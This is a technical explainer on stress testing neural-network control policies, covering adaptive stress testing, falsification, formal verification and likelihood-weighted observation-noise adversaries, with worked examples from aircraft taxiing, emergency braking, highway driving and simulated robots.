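# Stress testing neural-network policies and image-based controllers

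## What is being tested, and what counts as a failure?

Stress testing a neural-network controller means searching, usually in simulation, for conditions under which the controller breaks a safety requirement. A controller, or policy, is a function that maps what a system observes to an action, for example a camera image to a steering angle. Engineers increasingly train controllers, either on labelled examples or by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. A trained policy can perform well over thousands of ordinary simulated runs and still steer a car off the road when it receives one particular series of sensor errors or images. Formal verification, by contrast, is an attempt to prove that no such series exists.

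### The closed loop

A policy acts over and over. An observation leads to an action, the action changes the state of the vehicle, and the new state produces the next observation. This cycle is the closed loop, and one equation describes a single turn of it:

$$s_{t+1} = f\bigl(s_t,\ \pi(h(s_t, e_t) + n_t)\bigr)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, such as a position and a heading. The sensor $h$ turns the state into an observation, and $e_t$ is everything in the surroundings that affects the observation but is not part of the state, such as light, weather or paint on the ground. $n_t$ is noise on the observation, $\pi$ is the policy, and $f$ is the dynamics, which determine how an action moves the vehicle. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) uses the same form for a camera-based control system, apart from the noise term.

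A disturbance is anything the tester may vary at a time step. If the sensor reports the state directly, as a position or a speed, the natural disturbance is an error $n_t$ in those few numbers. With a camera, $n_t$ is a change to the pixels, and even a small image has more than a hundred of them. The tester may also want to vary the scene, $e_t$, but nobody can write down the set of images a real camera might produce at a given state. Researchers therefore often replace the camera with a perception surrogate, a generative model $g$ that produces a plausible image from the state and latent variables $z_t$, which control the variation that the state does not determine. The loop is then $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(g(s_t, z_t)))$, and the disturbance is $z_t$.

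Disturbances can act on the system's surroundings as well as its sensors. In one example from *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), a car approaches a crosswalk and the tester controls both the pedestrian's movements and the noise on the car's sensors. The system under test is whatever the tester holds fixed and wants to see fail, meaning the policy and any parts that always run with it.

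### Aircraft taxiing and emergency braking

Much of the research on camera-based controllers uses the same two simulated vehicles. One is an aircraft that has to stay on a runway while it taxis. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, set the problem up in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolling at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. The aircraft steers by a camera on its right wing that takes one picture a second. Its state consists of the crosstrack position $p$, which is the sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error $\theta$, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the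 dynamics as

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi_t$$

where $v$ is the taxi speed, $L$ = 5 m is the distance between the front and back wheels, and $\phi$ is the steering angle. In the later verification work the time step $\Delta t$ is 0.05 s and the controller picks a new steering angle once a second, so each image governs twenty updates.

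The network receives a grayscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels. To produce it, Julian and colleagues start from a colour image of 200 by 360 pixels, crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, convert the rest to grayscale and resize it to 128 by 256. They then divide it into 128 square boxes and replace each box with the average of its sixteen brightest pixels, which preserves the painted lines. Finally, they shift all the values so that their mean is 0.5, which helps the network handle different lighting and reduces the range of possible adversarial changes.

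A perception network, TinyTaxiNet, turns this image into estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ of the state. Julian and colleagues kept it small, with three hidden layers and 32 rectified linear units (the simple on-off elements of many neural networks), because tools that analyse networks exactly slow down sharply as the number of units grows. Boeing's TaxiNet, the subject of *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), is a different network, though it also estimates crosstrack and heading error from a camera on the right wing.

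The steering itself involves no learning. In the version that Katz and colleagues use, a proportional law sets

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

so that an aircraft to one side of the centreline steers back toward it, and more sharply the further away it is. The numbers fit a position in metres and angles in degrees: 10 m off the centreline, the law gives 7.4° of steering. In radians the same offset would give more than a full turn. The original stress test had a different law, a rudder command of $0.015\hat p + 0.008\hat\theta$, so its results and the later ones concern closely related controllers and not one identical controller. In both, the aircraft fails when $|p|$ exceeds 10 m.

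The state does not include the aircraft's distance along the runway. Two images taken at the same $p$ and $\theta$ can therefore differ, because one may show a dash of the centreline and the other the gap between dashes. A latent variable has to represent this kind of variation.

The other vehicle is a car that must stop before it hits a stationary car ahead, simulated in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The system comes from *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020). It uses a convolutional network, trained on 8,160 simulated images, to estimate the distance to the obstacle. The braking policy takes that estimate and the car's speed. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) reports that the policy learned over 1,000 simulated episodes with deep deterministic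 policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement-learning method for continuous actions. The reward favoured stopping between 1 and 3 m short of the obstacle.

Cai, Fan and Bak turned this system into a verification benchmark, with distances $d$ up to 60 m, speeds $v$ up to 30 m/s, an image of 32 by 32 pixels and a new braking command $u$, between 0 and 1, twenty times a second. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write its dynamics in physical units:

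$$d_{t+1} = d_t - v_t\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - (2.53 + 5.40\,u_t)\,\Delta t$$

The car loses 2.53 m/s of speed every second without braking and 7.93 m/s at full braking. (Cai and colleagues print the constants as 0.0042 and 0.009, which express the same decelerations per time step and as fractions of 30 m/s.) A failure is a run in which the distance reaches zero before the speed does. The policy receives the true speed, but a perception network estimates the distance from the camera image. One version uses a grayscale image and a convolutional network, and the other uses a colour image and a network with attention, the mechanism behind transformers.

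### Why tests of single images say little about driving

The obvious way to check a perception network is one image at a time. A tester can measure its average error on a set of labelled images, or can establish local robustness, the property that the output changes little when one given input changes within a small bound. For an image $o$ and a network $F$ with one output, Julian and colleagues write the property as

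$$\|\tilde o\|_\infty < \delta \ \Rightarrow\ |F(o + \tilde o) - F(o)| < \varepsilon$$

A mathematical tool can sometimes prove that, for a given image, the controller's output changes by less than $\varepsilon$ if no pixel changes by as much as $\delta$. But the proof doesn't show how large an $\varepsilon$ the aircraft can tolerate, since that depends on how the errors affect its flight over many steps.

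When an aircraft with a wheelbase of 5 m taxis at 5 m/s, a steering angle of 1° turns it by about 1° per second. Suppose it starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, with nothing to correct its course. If the steering error alternates each second between 1° left and 1° right, the aircraft drifts about two thirds of a metre in 15 seconds. If the error is always 1° to the left, the heading error keeps growing and the aircraft crosses the edge of the runway after about 15 seconds. The size of the steering error at each step is the same in both cases, so any score that averages that size is also the same.

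Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained many networks to steer in the CARLA driving simulator and compared each network's error on recorded images with how well it drove. Two models with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. One measure they tried multiplies each signed steering error by the speed, adds up the results over several steps, and then takes the absolute value. Errors in opposite directions therefore cancel, as they do in driving, while a steady bias to one side adds up. They argue that such a bias inevitably ends in a crash.

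That claim is too strong once feedback is included. Suppose the taxiing example includes the steering law again, with perfect perception and the same constant error of 1°. The aircraft moves sideways only until the correction balances the error, about 1.35 m from the centreline, and stays at that distance. A steady error that would make an uncorrected vehicle fail is harmless here. The dangerous errors are those that the feedback loop fails to correct in time, perhaps because they change as the aircraft moves. Inspecting images separately cannot distinguish these from harmless errors.

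Current driving models show the gap on a larger scale. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested released models that plan a car's path from camera images. Given single frames logged during human drives, four of the models planned 86 to 95% of turns successfully. When the same four drove the car in photorealistic simulators, they passed 9 to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The logged frames all lie on or near a human driver's path, so a model tested on them never has to recover from its own mistakes. Gao and colleagues also found that rotating the car 4° toward a model's weaker side at the entry to a junction made each of the three models they tried fail between about a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused almost no such failures.

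### Failure events and disturbance models

A test over many steps needs a precise statement of what must not happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes safety properties, which require that some bad event never occurs, from liveness properties, which require that some good event eventually occurs. A single finite run can refute a safety property but not a liveness property, because the good event could still happen later. A failure event is a state or trajectory that breaks the safety property. In the taxiing problem it is any state with $|p|$ > 10 m, and in the braking problem it is a distance of zero with the car still moving.

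Some failure events would occur under any controller. A car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop under full braking, so a run that begins at that speed 40 m from the obstacle always ends in a collision. The braking benchmark includes some starting states like this.

The tester also needs some idea of which disturbances are plausible because, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a sufficiently hostile environment can nearly always force a failure in many domains. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into one's lane too late for any driver to avoid it. A disturbance model is a probability distribution $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ that gives the likelihood of each disturbance $x_t$ in operation, given the state $s_t$. Experts can write one down, or engineers can fit one to data. For pixel changes, Julian and colleagues use a normal distribution over the size of the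 largest change to any pixel. It peaks at zero, so faint noise is likely and strong noise is unlikely.

Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different time steps are independent, as do Julian and colleagues. The assumption simplifies the mathematics and may well hold for electronic noise. But a low sun or a long skid mark stays in view for several seconds. A model with independent steps will rate the resulting run of similar errors as less likely than it really is, which distorts any ranking of failures by likelihood based on that model.

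How a tester can search for failures depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the tester chooses inputs and observes results without using knowledge of the system's internals. White-box access includes a mathematical description of the internals, such as a network's weights and the equations of motion, and grey-box access lies in between. Lee and colleagues had very limited black-box access when they tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, which they received as compiled software with a hidden internal state. They could not set the disturbances directly, so their search chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. Corso and colleagues note that a network with millions of parameters may have to count as a black box even when every weight is known. A single test can also mix levels of access. For example, a search for pixel noise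 can treat the flight simulator as a black box and the network as a white box.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is the search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. With $E$ for the set of failure states and $T$ for the step at which the run ends, Lee and colleagues state the objective as

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

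The product is the likelihood of the whole sequence. An exhaustive search is infeasible because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Six possible disturbances at each of 30 steps give more than $10^{23}$ sequences.

AST therefore turns the problem into one of reinforcement learning. The policy under test stays frozen and becomes part of the simulator. A second agent, the adversary, observes the simulator's state where it can, chooses a disturbance at each step and collects a reward:

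$$R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -m & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a non-negative constant. The miss distance $m$ measures how far the run stayed from failing, for instance the distance in metres between the aircraft and the edge of the runway. Without that term, all harmless runs of equal likelihood would earn the same reward, and the adversary could not tell which came closer to failure. The logarithm appears because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product in the objective.

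The terminal rewards have to outweigh the rest. Suppose that a crash takes 20 disturbances with a log-likelihood of −8 each, for a total of −160, while a quiet run of the same length totals −40. Unless $R_E$ and $m$ together exceed 120, the adversary gets a higher reward by leaving the vehicle alone. Koren and colleagues therefore set the reward for a failure to zero and add a very large fixed penalty to the distance term for any run that ends without one. Among the runs that fail, the most likely then has the highest total. The reward in AST does not depend on how severe a failure is, so an aircraft 1 cm past the edge counts the same as one in the grass. Once the adversary has found a failure, it works only on making that failure more likely.

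The most likely failure is useful to know because its likelihood is an upper bound on that of every other failure sequence. This is true only of the global optimum, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a local one. The overall probability of failure combines the likelihoods of all the sequences that end in failure, so a system with many improbable ways to crash may be more dangerous than one with a single likelier way. Corso and colleagues treat estimating that probability as a separate task.

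### Falsification, verification and what each can establish

Falsification is the search for any execution that violates a stated requirement, however unlikely. It usually minimises a margin of satisfaction, a number that is positive while the requirement holds and negative once the system has broken it. For the taxiing aircraft, the margin can be the smallest value of $10 - |p_t|$ during the run. An optimiser tries disturbance sequences, moving toward smaller margins. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* instead treats the search as planning a trajectory for a "meta-system" wrapped around the tested one, for controllers whose inputs are high-dimensional simulated sensor data. Falsification needs no disturbance model beyond the limits on what the tester may vary, so the failure it finds may depend on a sequence that would never occur.

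Formal verification seeks a proof that covers every execution at once. It needs white-box access to the policy, the dynamics and the source of the images. The proof relies on the reachable set, which contains every state that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states under any allowed disturbance. If the reachable set contains no failure state, the system is safe for those starting states. The exact reachable set can rarely be computed, so a verifier computes an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and may be larger. The system is proven safe if the over-approximation contains no failure state. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the failure state may lie outside the true reachable set.

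Researchers commonly divide the starting states into a grid of small cells and give each cell one of three verdicts. Akinwande and colleagues call a cell verified if the proof succeeded, falsified if a simulation from at least one start in the cell ended in failure, and unresolved otherwise. A falsified cell may also contain safe starts. Likelihood doesn't affect these verdicts, and a proof must hold for every allowed sequence of latent variables, however unlikely.

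One recorded sequence is enough to show that a failure exists, and anyone with the same simulator can replay it. A search that finds no failure shows much less, since it may have missed one. With random sampling, if 1,000 independent runs drawn from the disturbance model all end safely, the probability of failure under that model is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound is weak for a vehicle that makes thousands of trips, and AST cannot provide even this, because its runs are not independent draws.

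A proof can show that no failure exists within a model. For the camera-based systems, the model includes the perception surrogate, and the guarantees of Katz and colleagues cover only the images their generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces. Similarly, a failure found in simulation counts against the real vehicle only if the real camera and dynamics would behave like the simulated ones. But an engineer can check a single failure by replaying the suspicious sequence with better images or on a test track. Checking a proof's model requires comparing the surrogate with the camera over the whole range of conditions the proof covers.

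## How is the most likely observation noise that makes a trained policy fail found?

The simplest disturbance to search over is noise on a sensor that measures the state directly. The tester freezes a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a neural network as the policy) and adds noise $n_t$ to each observation. The noise does not directly change the true state, so it can cause a failure only through the actions the policy takes in response.

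### Likelihood as a cost

Suppose that the noise on reading $i$ at step $t$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, independently of all the other noise. Dividing each error by its standard deviation gives the standardised noise $z_{t,i} = n_{t,i}/\sigma_i$. The log-likelihood of a whole sequence of $T$ steps is then

$$\log p(n_0,\dots,n_{T-1}) = -\tfrac12\sum_{t}\sum_i z_{t,i}^2 \;-\; T\sum_i \log\bigl(\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}\bigr)$$

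If all runs have the same length, the last term is the same for every sequence. The most likely failure is therefore the solution of

$$\min\ J = \tfrac12\sum_{t}\sum_i z_{t,i}^2 \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

where $E$ is the set of failure states. A sequence with cost $J$ is $e^{-J}$ times as likely as a run with no noise at all. Doubling an error quadruples its cost, so several small errors are usually cheaper than one large error with the same effect.

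Some simulators stop when the policy fails, and then the last term does matter. Its size depends on the unit of measurement, so changing from metres to centimetres could make a search rank a short failure above a long one. A tester can avoid this by using $J$ and treating every step after the failure as noise-free.

### A nine-step example

Suppose the errors add up uncorrected, and the system fails if their sum after nine steps is at least 6 standard deviations. The most likely way to reach 6 is to divide it equally among the steps. Each error is then two thirds of a standard deviation, and half the sum of the squared errors is $9 \times \tfrac12 \times (\tfrac23)^2 = 2$. For a single error of 6 standard deviations, the same quantity is 18. The steady drift is therefore $e^{18-2} = e^{16}$, or about nine million, times as likely as the single jump.

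The most likely path alone does not give the probability of failure. The sum of nine independent errors has a standard deviation of 3, so a sum of 6 lies two standard deviations out, and about 2.3% of runs fail. The path's probability density, however, is about $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ when the errors are measured in standard deviations, and it changes with the units. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that readers can easily mistake such a value for evidence of exceptionally low risk. Corso and colleagues note that acceptance and certification depend on the failure probability.

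The most likely failure also does not look like a typical one. Half the sum of the squared standardized errors averages 4.5 for nine ordinary errors but is only 2 for the steady drift, so the drift is smaller than ordinary noise. The average for failing runs is about 6.9, because they contain a similar drift plus the usual scatter. An engineer who searched recorded data for nine nearly equal errors would probably not find any, even if the system failed often.

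A worst-case analysis sets a limit on each error and ignores likelihood within it. If the limit is half a standard deviation, the adversary can reach a total of only 4.5 and finds no failure. This is consistent with the 2.3% failure rate, because all nine errors stay within that limit in only about 0.02% of runs. Raising the limit above two thirds of a standard deviation makes failure possible. With a limit of one standard deviation, the adversary may push the total to 9, where half the sum of the squared errors, measured in standard deviations, is 4.5, because the analysis does not penalise less likely errors. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the same choice for a single input to a network: an attack can look for the smallest change that alters the output, or for the largest effect from a change of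 limited size.

The most likely path can still help to estimate the probability of failure. In importance sampling, the tester draws noise from a distribution that makes failures common, then weights each failing run by the ratio of its true likelihood to its likelihood under the altered distribution. In the example, the tester would centre each error on two thirds instead of zero. Half the runs would fail, none with a weight above $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, and the average weight over all runs, counting successful runs as zero, would be 2.3%. Lipkis and Agogino tried this on a simple runway problem whose failure probability has an exact formula. The true value was $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$, and ten million samples gave $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs to produce one failure.

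The estimate tends to be too low because it mainly covers failures near the path that the search found. If a sum of −6 were also a failure, the true probability would double, but samples centred on +⅔ would almost never reach that sum.

Feedback changes the most likely noise sequence that causes failure. Suppose that the policy removes a fifth of the accumulated error at each step. The effect of early noise then mostly disappears before the end, and the observation error at each step of the most likely failure sequence is proportional to its remaining influence. It rises from 0.37 standard deviations at the first step to 2.2 at the last. The sequence's negative log-likelihood, omitting the constant term, increases from 2 without feedback to 6.6, and the failure probability falls to about 0.014%.

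### Why a frozen policy gives a Markov decision process

A linear example can be solved exactly, but a problem with a neural network in the loop generally requires a search. The tester's problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard setting for reinforcement learning, which makes the search easier to organise. An MDP consists of states, actions, a rule for moving between states, and a reward. The next state, or its probabilities, must depend only on the current state and action.

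While a policy is still learning, its response to a given observation keeps changing. After the tester freezes it, the policy is just one more fixed function inside the simulator. With the surroundings held fixed, the loop becomes

$$s_{t+1} = f\bigl(s_t,\ \pi(h(s_t)+n_t)\bigr) = F(s_t, n_t)$$

The tester's action is $n_t$, and its cost, $\tfrac12\|z_t\|^2$, depends only on that action. Let $V_k(s)$ be the lowest cost of causing a failure from state $s$ with $k$ steps left. It is zero in a failure state. When no steps are left it is infinite in every other state, and with steps remaining it follows

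$$V_k(s) = \min_{n}\Bigl[\tfrac12\|z\|^2 + V_{k-1}\bigl(F(s,n)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

In the nine-step example, the only part of the state that matters is the distance $r$ still to go. The recursion gives $V_k = r^2/2k$, and the best next error is $r/k$. At the start this is 6/9, as before. If the first four errors had added up to only 1, the best plan would be an error of 1 at each of the other five steps.

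If the policy has a memory, as recurrent networks do, the state $s$ has to include the memory's contents. Otherwise the same noise in what looks like the same state could lead to different actions.

With two or three state variables, a computer can solve the recursion on a grid. For anything larger, testers use tree search or train a second neural network as the adversary. The tree search of Lee and colleagues works even when the simulator hides its state, because replaying the same random seeds leads back to the same point. Each branch of the tree is a seed. The search adds a new branch at a point only if the number of existing branches is below a limit that grows slowly with the number of visits. Otherwise it follows the branch with the highest value of

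$$Q_i + c\,\sqrt{\ln N / N_i}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the average total reward so far after choosing branch $i$, $N_i$ is how many times the search has chosen that branch, $N$ is the number of visits to the point where the branches start, and $c$ sets how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. Beyond the edge of the tree, the search picks random seeds until the run ends. It keeps the best complete run it has seen.

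A search over seeds cannot set the irrelevant errors to zero, because the noise each seed produces is random. Each unnecessary error lowers the noise's log-likelihood by ½ on average. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared tree search with a neural-network adversary that chose noise directly, in a crosswalk scenario like the one described earlier. The neural network found more likely collisions with fewer simulator steps, and much of the gap in likelihood came from irrelevant noise that the tree search left in.

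Their reward also shows how a small change in the penalty can change the answer. At each step it was $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which for independent noise is $\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}$. The true log-likelihood falls with the square of $M$, but this reward falls more and more slowly as $M$ grows. In the nine-step example, the total penalty would be 4.6 for the steady drift and 1.9 for the single jump. A perfect optimiser would therefore choose the jump, even though it is nine million times less likely than the drift.

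### State-adversarial decision processes

The worst-case version of the problem has its own formal theory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define a state-adversarial MDP, in which an adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\hat s$, from a permitted set $B(s)$. The set might contain all states in which no reading is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. The policy acts on $\hat s$, but the environment moves on from $s$. For a fixed policy, the lowest expected total reward that an adversary can force satisfies

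$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

where $R$ is the policy's own reward, $p$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\gamma<1$ discounts later rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the right-hand side over and over converges to this worst case.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) and the state-adversarial MDP both treat the frozen policy as part of the environment, but they penalize noise differently. AST penalizes each error according to how unlikely it is. The state-adversarial problem allows any error inside $B(s)$ without penalty and forbids errors outside it. The two approaches treat noise equivalently if the disturbance model is uniform over $B(s)$ and that set has the same size in every state, because all permitted sequences of a given length are then equally likely. Their goals also differ,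 since the state-adversarial adversary tries to lower the policy's reward, and a low reward may mean a crash or only slow progress.

The theory also links robustness at one input to performance over a whole run. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss of expected reward by a constant times the largest change that permitted noise can cause in the policy's action probabilities. They measure this change by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The constant is $2\bigl[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\bigr]$ times the largest one-step reward $R_{\max}$, or about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$ at the common setting $\gamma = 0.99$. The expected total rewards of two policies can differ by at most $200\,R_{\max}$ at that setting, so the bound is informative only if the total variation distance stays below about 0.01. For most trained policies, searching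 for damaging noise is likely to reveal more than the bound does.

In a follow-up, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a neural network to choose the noise. At each step the network proposes an error and the program clips it to the permitted range. The frozen policy then acts, and the adversary receives the negative of the policy's reward. The method needs no access to the policy's weights. They tested policies that control four simulated robots and averaged the reward over 50 episodes:

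| Robot | No noise | Random noise | Noise that most changes each action | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |

All the noise in a given row has the same size limit. For the four-legged Ant, random noise reduced the policy's reward by less than a tenth, while the learned adversary made the robot move in the wrong direction. The fourth column comes from an attack that maximises the change in the action at each step separately. It did less damage than the learned adversary in all four cases, which is consistent with the size of individual errors being a poor guide to where a run will end. The comparison somewhat favours the learned adversary because its figures are the best from several training settings.

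Such failures do not always come from the neural network. Zhang and colleagues built a small grid world in which the policy was a lookup table, optimal when its observations were correct. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one cell made the agent hit a trap repeatedly. A policy can be fragile because it treats its observations as correct, even if its output changes smoothly with them.

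### Experiments with driving policies

The results on the four robots show how bad the worst permitted noise is, but not how likely it is. The same is true of the largest search on trained driving policies among these studies. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) tested two neural networks that follow another car on a highway at a gap of two seconds, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. The adversary drove the car in front and earned more reward as the gap shrank. Its acceleration had to stay between −6 and 2 m/s², and its speed within one of four ranges. For each network and speed range, they trained five adversaries for 2,500 episodes each, for a total of 100,000 episodes and over 8,000 simulated hours.

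The adversaries caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation policy and 16 with the reinforcement-learning policy, all 16 outside the speed range on which both policies had trained. Earlier tests with manually defined manoeuvres, ten hours for each policy, had produced no collisions. The imitation policy had looked safer in those tests because its smallest gap was 24 m, compared with 8 m for the reinforcement-learning policy. The adversaries exposed a flaw in the imitation policy, which speeds up whenever the gap exceeds two seconds, even if the car ahead is braking hard.

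Kuutti and colleagues deliberately kept the observations correct so that any collision could be attributed to the policy rather than its sensors. They also didn't account for likelihood, apart from limiting speed and acceleration. Their experiment supports treating a frozen network as part of the environment, but it doesn't show how often a real driver would brake in the harmful pattern.

Most tests that weight observation noise by likelihood have used rule-based planners, although Julian and colleagues applied AST to the taxiing network. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test, on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks from Torc Robotics. The planner selects paths by a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them, with no learned policy. In the simulated scenario, another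 vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in that vehicle's perceived position. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation that grows with distance.

Ordinary sampling from this noise model produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, so the failure probability for this scenario and noise model is below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. A trained AST adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. That rate measures how well the adversary learned its task, not how often the truck would crash in service.

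However, the adversary did not find the most likely failure. Warner and colleagues also used a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to sample many different failures. Only 3.1% of its runs ended in a collision, but their log-likelihood averaged −1,491, compared with −2,870 for AST. The comparison is rough because the totals also depend on how long each run lasted. The likelier collisions had noise about as probable as that in ordinary runs. An analysis of the AST noise partly explained the gap. A collision required errors to the left, but the adversary first added needless errors to the right. Under a zero-mean normal model, needless noise always lowers the likelihood, so the search had not converged on the optimum.

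The size of the penalty for runs without a collision also affected the outcome. With a penalty of 1,000, 72% of training runs ended in a collision, at an average log-likelihood of −2,124. With a penalty of 10,000, 96% did, but the average fell to −5,360. These training runs were short, at 300 episodes, and the trend was not smooth: a penalty of 5,000 gave only 55%. A "most likely failure" found with a single setting may therefore mostly reflect that setting. The noise with the most influence still came just before the collision, as in the feedback example.

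### When the errors are not independent

Most of this work treats errors at different steps as independent. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), for example, uses independent normal noise over 23 steps at a road junction. Errors in real sensors are often related from one step to the next. A camera mounted at a slight angle gives an error in the same direction all day. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) observe in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* that uncertainty in practice is usually coupled across time, although earlier research on robust reinforcement learning typically studied independent noise.

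If the noise is modeled as independent at each step, an error of one standard deviation that persists for 100 steps has a log-likelihood 50 lower than no error, which makes it $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, times as likely. But if the error is a fixed bias that varies across sensors with the same standard deviation, 16% of sensors will have at least this much error in a given direction.

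Correlation between the errors also changes the failure probability. In the nine-step example without feedback, if the errors keep their standard deviation of 1 but any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the probability of failure rises from 2.3% to 6.8%. If the error is a fixed bias, the same at every step, the probability is 25%. Lipkis and Agogino note that neglecting even a small correlation between steps can make a real failure mode impossible to find.

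*Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (2023) compares how noise redrawn at every step and noise fixed for a whole episode affect a trained recurrent policy for a robot that pushes a box to a target position. Each type of noise was tested in 1,000 simulated episodes. The policy succeeded in 99.1% of episodes without noise and in 99.0% with redrawn noise, which had standard deviations of 0.45 cm in position and 0.09 radians in angle. With fixed noise of the same size, success fell to 84.5%, and the average time to reach the target rose from 5.4 to 9.1 seconds.

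Part of that drop was probably unavoidable. The box had to end within 0.75 cm and about 10° of the target, and a fixed error of this kind exceeds one of those tolerances in about 29% of episodes. A policy that stopped when the box appeared to be in place would have failed in all of those episodes. The experiment therefore shows that lasting errors do more harm than passing errors of the same size, but it doesn't show that a better policy could have avoided all of that harm.

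One defence of the simple model is that it need not be realistic if it is pessimistic. Warner and colleagues point out that real sensor noise is skewed, expensive to measure and specific to the hardware. They treat their normal distribution as an upper limit that a sensor must meet, and argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. This holds when the errors differ only in size. But in the nine-step example, a sensor whose error is a fixed bias with a standard deviation of 0.5 causes a failure 9.1% of the time, four times as often as the independent model, even though its errors are half as large. A sensor specification would have to limit how long errors last as well as how large they are.

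The more direct reply is to model the correlation. Independence is a convenience, and the search doesn't depend on it. A simple alternative for one reading is

$$n_t = \rho\, n_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sigma w_t$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between successive errors and the $w_t$ are independent standard normal variables. The adversary chooses $w_t$ instead of $n_t$ and pays $\tfrac12 w_t^2$. The previous error becomes part of the state, so the problem is still an MDP. With $\rho = 0.95$, the bias that lasted 100 steps costs 1.8 instead of 50. For a permanent bias, the adversary can choose a single offset at the start of the run and pay for it once.

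The answer then depends on $\rho$, which somebody has to measure. If $\rho$ is 0.8 instead of 0.95, the negative log-likelihood of the same bias relative to no error rises to 6, which makes the bias about 70 times less likely relative to no error. The data are hard to collect because a bias that lasts for a whole journey supplies only one sample per journey, however many readings the sensor takes. A generative model trained on recorded errors could represent skew and correlation together, but it would have few examples of the rare sequences that matter most. An optimiser that maximises likelihood will tend to select harmful sequences to which such a model assigns too high a likelihood. The additional state variables also make the search larger.

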